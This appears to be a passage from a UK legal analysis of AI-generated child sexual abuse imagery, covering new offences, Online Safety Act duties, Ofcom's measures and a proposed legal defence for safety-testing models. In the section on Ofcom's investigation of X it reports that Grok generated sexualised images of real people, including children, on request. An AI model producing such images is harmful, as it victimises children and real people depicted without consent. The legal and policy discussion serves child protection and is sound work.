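Section 75 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the offence from advice about "abusing children sexually" to advice about "creating CSA images", and removes the exclusion for pseudo-photographs. The drafters mentioned the creation of prohibited images separately, presumably because creating one is not an offence they could have added to the list.

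The new definition may still have a gap. In England and Wales it covers advice about making indecent images, and about sexual offences "against a person under the age of 16". Building a generator is not an offence against any particular person, so a guide that explained only how to build one might not be covered. In practice a guide to building a generator would usually discuss the images too, and a jury could convict on that basis. A prosecutor might also argue that a digital guide is itself a "thing" that facilitates the creation of CSA images, and so counts as a generator, for which the maximum sentence is five years. But a court might reject that argument because it would make section 75 largely unnecessary for digital guides.

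Scottish law avoids this problem because its list of relevant crimes includes the generator offence by name. Section 76 creates the Scottish offence of possessing such guides, also with a three-year maximum. Unlike the English definition, it covers advice about many sexual offences against 16- and 17-year-olds. It does not cover guides to drawing obscene cartoons.

A person who can prove a legitimate reason for having a guide has a defence, which is not the case for a generator. It is also a defence that they had not read the guide and had no reason to suspect what it was, or that they received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

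### Running a site for abusers

Section 77 makes it an offence to carry out certain internet activities intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse, whether or not AI is involved. The activities are providing an internet service, helping to maintain one, controlling access to its content (as a moderator does) and facilitating the sharing of content on it. The prosecution does not have to prove that any particular abuse followed. The maximum sentence is ten years.

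The Home Office says that prosecutors have usually charged the moderators and administrators of abuse sites with indecent-image offences, and that a specific offence will better reflect how serious their role is. The maximum sentence for distributing indecent images is also ten years, so section 77 does not allow a longer one. Its advantage is more likely to be that the prosecution does not have to connect the defendant to an image. A moderator who approves new members and settles arguments may never post one. Nelson, who ran a paedophile chatroom, would have been an obvious candidate for the charge.

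The requirement of intention also protects ordinary companies. A messaging service does not commit the offence merely because it knows that some of its customers are abusers. The same would be true of a site that hosts AI models, unless its operators meant to help the people who use them for abuse.

The offence applies throughout the UK, and to UK nationals and companies anywhere in the world. It also covers what foreign nationals living in Britain do abroad, if the conduct is a crime where it takes place. A court will assume that it is unless the defendant formally challenges this. Someone who ran a site abroad and later moved to Britain can be prosecuted on the same condition.

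### Which offences are in force

On 25 August 2026, the official text of the Act still marked all the offences in sections 72 to 80 as prospective, meaning that Parliament had passed them but they were not yet in force. The law firm DWF correctly wrote in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that "only certain provisions" began on 29 June, and these included the nudification offence. Gordons LLP and several other law firms wrongly said that the Act would come into force at the end of June.

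Section 255 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 divides the power to start them:

| Provisions | Who sets the start date |
|---|---|
| Generators in England and Wales (72), guides in England, Wales and Northern Ireland (75), online services (77 to 80) | UK government |
| Generators in Northern Ireland (73) | Northern Ireland's Department of Justice |
| Generators and guides in Scotland (74 and 76) | Scottish Ministers |

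The Scottish offences are not in force. The first Scottish commencement regulations, listed in *All New Legislation* (2026) for 26 November, bring only sections 121 and 126(1) and (2) into force, on 9 December.

The position outside Scotland is less certain. The UK government has been bringing the Act into force in stages. *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the new pornography offences began on 6 November. On that date, the official contents page of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 listed only section 242 with a future start date. The offences outside Scotland had therefore either begun since late August or still had no start date. Until a commencement regulation or order names a section, it is safest to assume that the section is not yet in force.

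The commencement date matters most for possession. A person who deleted a fine-tuned model before section 72 came into force did not commit the new offence by having owned it, but anyone who still had the model on that date can be guilty from then on, even if they acquired it years earlier.

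## What companies must do, and what they may test

The criminal offences mainly catch people who set out to make, collect or share abuse images. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to the companies whose services those people use. It requires each company to assess the risk of abuse material on its service, reduce that risk and remove the material it finds, so a company can break the Act even if it didn't want or know about any particular image. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces these duties.

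### How crimes become duties

The Act covers search engines and "user-to-user" services that have links with the UK. User-to-user services let people share content with each other, and Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, gives social media, forums, message boards and dating apps as examples. Services that publish pornography also have to check their visitors' ages.

Schedule 6 to the Act lists existing child abuse offences, including making, sharing or possessing indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, possessing prohibited images and possessing a paedophile manual. Content that amounts to one of these offences is "priority illegal content". A company doesn't have to work out whether a realistic picture is a photograph or came from an AI model, because the list covers both. It must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that someone has committed the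 offence and no reasonable grounds to think a defence would succeed, which is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out the duties, which took effect in March 2025. A user-to-user service must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that people will encounter illegal content on it or use it to commit priority offences. It must also take proportionate measures to stop people encountering priority content, minimise how long such content stays up, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

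It is unclear whether Schedule 6 now includes the offence of making, possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator. In November 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) named cyberflashing and encouraging or assisting serious self-harm as new priority offences, but did not mention image-generators.

Whether the generator offence is on the list matters most to sites where users share AI models. The Act's definition of content includes data of any kind, so a model file can be illegal content. If the offence is on the list, these sites must take proportionate steps to keep such models off, as well as remove the ones they learn about. If it is not, the Act's weaker duties on other illegal content apply only where the victim or intended victim of the offence is an individual. A model that reproduces a particular child's likeness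 might meet that condition, but one that produces invented children probably would not.

The offence of possessing a paedophile manual was already on the list, so once Parliament's extension of that offence to guides on making CSA images is in force, the list should cover those guides automatically.

### Reporting to the National Crime Agency

A company that detects child abuse content must also report it to the National Crime Agency (NCA), the UK's lead agency against serious and organised crime. Section 66 of the Online Safety Act imposes this duty, and the Act leaves the content, format and timing of reports to regulations. Digital Watch's *Ofcom tightens online safety enforcement across major platforms* gives April 2026 as the requirement's start date.

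A British provider must report everything it detects and has not already reported. A foreign provider must report only material with a link to the UK, such as a suspect or child located there. Material that a company already reports to a foreign body counts as reported. American companies therefore don't have to send the same file twice, because US law already requires them to report to a US clearing house, which passes on British cases.

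Content counts as detected when the company becomes aware of it, whether through its own software or a user's complaint. Section 66 does not itself require anyone to search for content. It makes no exception for AI images, because it uses the same list of offences as the other duties.

### Ofcom's measures of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom made its final decisions on a package of new measures, but the measures do not yet have legal effect. News accounts differ on whether they are proposals or final rules. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) contains draft amendments to four existing codes and a draft of one new code on detecting unknown content. In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, a statement to Parliament, the online safety minister (Murray, 2026) explains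 that either House has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later. The 40 days exclude long recesses, so the Christmas break pushes the end of the period into January. This fits the February 2027 start date in Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026).

Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) says that sites and apps "must" introduce more robust measures, while Murray told Parliament that Ofcom "recommends" them. The duties in the Act are compulsory, but the codes describe one way of meeting them. A UK government memorandum explains that a company may choose other measures if it can show that they work as well, but the law treats a company that follows every relevant measure in a code as having complied. Most companies will probably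 follow the codes, because otherwise they would have to convince the regulator that their own measures work as well.

One of the measures is hash matching, in which software compares each upload with a database of digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Ofcom's first code, finalised in December 2024, already recommended this for CSAM, as Smith (2025) notes in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*. The new package extends it to pornography sites that carry users' uploads. Hash matching works well against photographs that abusers have circulated for years, but it can't recognise a newly generated image until someone has found it and added its fingerprint to the database.

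For AI material, the more important measure is therefore automated detection of images that nobody has catalogued. Martin reports that this applies only to large platforms and to content that users share publicly. Ofcom had also proposed automatic detection of fraud, but dropped it because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in the tools for CSAM images. Covering only public content is a large limitation. Hugh Nelson took his commissions in an encrypted chatroom, and a tool that scans public posts would not have detected them.

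Platforms would also have to ban users. Murray's statement covers people who "generate, share or upload" child abuse content, including anyone who makes an image with a platform's own AI tool, even if they never post it. According to Martin, the bans are permanent for adults, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted images. The exceptions exist partly because someone could send a person CSAM to get them banned.

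A permanent ban makes the accuracy of detection tools more important. A database match can be wrong, but assessing a new image is harder because the software has to estimate a stranger's age and decide whether the picture is indecent. Juries can find both difficult. Smith, writing about the proposals in 2025, pointed out that requirements to detect and block content affect users' freedom of expression and so must be clear enough to satisfy human rights law. He also noted that EU law forbids the kind of general monitoring obligation that the British Act envisages. These objections are weaker for abuse images than for most content, since almost nobody has a lawful reason to post one, but they still apply when software wrongly flags a parent's holiday photograph.

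Ofcom did not require companies to scan images on users' phones before encryption, and said it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". Martin reports that, for encrypted groups, Ofcom's guidance lets a platform judge the whole group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms supported by a British police report. Section 121 of the Act separately lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, even in private messages. The accuracy standards for that software came into force only in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met them.

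### Which AI services fall outside the Act

Parliament wrote the Act for services that carry other people's content. Katten's *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms* explains that the law treats an AI image posted on a social network the same as content that a person made. A chatbot that answers one user in private does not carry other people's content. Ofcom (2026) says that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

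| Service | Duties on illegal content? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Social network where users post AI images | Yes | Users share the images with each other |
| Site where users upload and download models | Yes | It is a user-to-user service, although a model file may not itself be priority content |
| Chatbot that searches the web | Only for what it finds by searching | The images it creates are not search results |
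| Private image generator that can make pornography | No | It only has to check that users are adults |
| Private image generator that cannot | No | The Act does not cover it |
| Model running on the user's own computer | No | No online service is involved |

If a private image generator (the fourth row) produces an indecent image of a child on request, the company's only duty under the Online Safety Act may be to make sure that the customer is over 18. The customer has committed a crime, but a company that was merely careless has broken neither the Act nor the criminal law. The duty to report to the NCA does not apply either, because it covers only user-to-user and search services.

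### The investigation of X over Grok

Ofcom encountered this gap in January 2026. People were using the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X to create and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Within weeks X said it had put measures in place to address the problem.

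Ofcom could investigate X because users were sharing the pictures there. Grok is also a separate service, which can produce the same sort of picture for one user in private. On 3 February Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". It could consider only whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

In its latest published update, on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X but did not reach a decision. It had found that some accounts without age verification could still see pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making findings on them. It is now focusing on X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including CSAM. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate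 content* (The News International, 2026) describes this as a new phase in which Ofcom will decide whether X met its duties. Ofcom itself says, more cautiously, that it is still gathering evidence and has not yet concluded that there are reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law. If it does, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it makes a final decision. It promised another update by the end of the year.

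The same article, citing Reuters, reports that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people on request, even when users said the subjects had not consented. Nine months is not unusually long for a case of this size, and Ofcom must treat the company fairly for any fine to survive an appeal. But a user can make an image in seconds, so enforcement after the event can do little for the children in the first images. Its main value is in what other companies do to avoid the same treatment.

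### The power to extend the regime

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers close the gap by making regulations that amend the Online Safety Act to cover AI services, without another Act of Parliament. There is little sign that they have used this power. In October 2026 Woodhouse still described the regime as applying to user-to-user and search services, and Murray did not announce any extension to chatbots in the November statement.

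Drafting the regulations will not be easy. The existing duties are about stopping people from "encountering" illegal content, a word that fits someone who scrolls past an image better than someone who asks a model to make one. Ministers will also have to decide who is responsible when one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third runs it on a website. The regulations could place duties on developers before they release a model, but they won't be able to control copies that people have already downloaded.

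### Testing a model without committing a crime

A careful developer wants to know before release whether a model can produce abuse images, and the direct test is to prompt it for one. If the model produces the image, the tester has committed the offence of making an indecent image, whatever the motive. Even if it doesn't, the tester might have attempted the offence, though a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent against someone who hoped the prompt would fail.

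The 1978 Act has a defence for a person who proves that making an image was "necessary" to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that safety testing prevents crime, but no sensible company would want its staff to rely on this defence. They would have to prove necessity at a criminal trial, and a prosecutor could reply that there were other ways to reduce the risk, such as checking training data against databases of known abuse images or studying how the model handles lawful requests. These methods are useful, but they do not show for certain what the model will do when an offender uses it.

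The 2026 Act's testing defence lets ministers make regulations under which approved bodies can, without committing an offence, test whether AI models can produce illegal images. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, it said it would approve AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and that the tests would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults who had not consented.

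The defence protects nobody until ministers make regulations, and it is unclear whether they have. Murray did not mention any in the November statement. Until regulations are in force and a body has its approval, its staff should assume the ordinary law applies to them. The regulations will need to settle, among other things, how long testers may keep the images, who may look at them, and what happens to a model that fails. British approval will not protect a company under the law of any other country where it runs tests, which limits its value to American developers.

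### Should assessment be compulsory?

The testing defence permits testing but does not require it. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed an amendment to the Bill that would have made companies assess the risk of people using their services to create CSAM. The amendment did not become law.

The case for it is strong. Companies that volunteer for testing probably already take the problem seriously. A company can repair a hosted service after a scandal, as X says it has done, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The present law is also inconsistent. A hobbyists' forum with a few hundred members must assess the risk that somebody will post an abuse image, while a company whose private image generator has millions of users need not assess the risk that the generator will make one.

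The government chose voluntary testing and a power to extend the Online Safety Act later. The best argument for this is that a duty needs a regulator, guidance and penalties, all of which the Act already has, so adding AI services to it is tidier than putting a separate duty into a criminal justice statute. That argument is persuasive only if ministers use the power reasonably soon. Compulsory testing would also oblige many more people to handle illegal images, including some in small firms with no experience of doing so safely. This is not a reason to reject compulsory assessment, because a company can assess its training data, safeguards and users' behaviour without making any images.

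The European Union has gone further on safeguards. From 2 December 2026, its AI Act bans AI systems intended to produce CSAM and the marketing of any system without reasonable measures to prevent it from doing so. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but not imprisonment, which is a possible sentence for the British generator offence.
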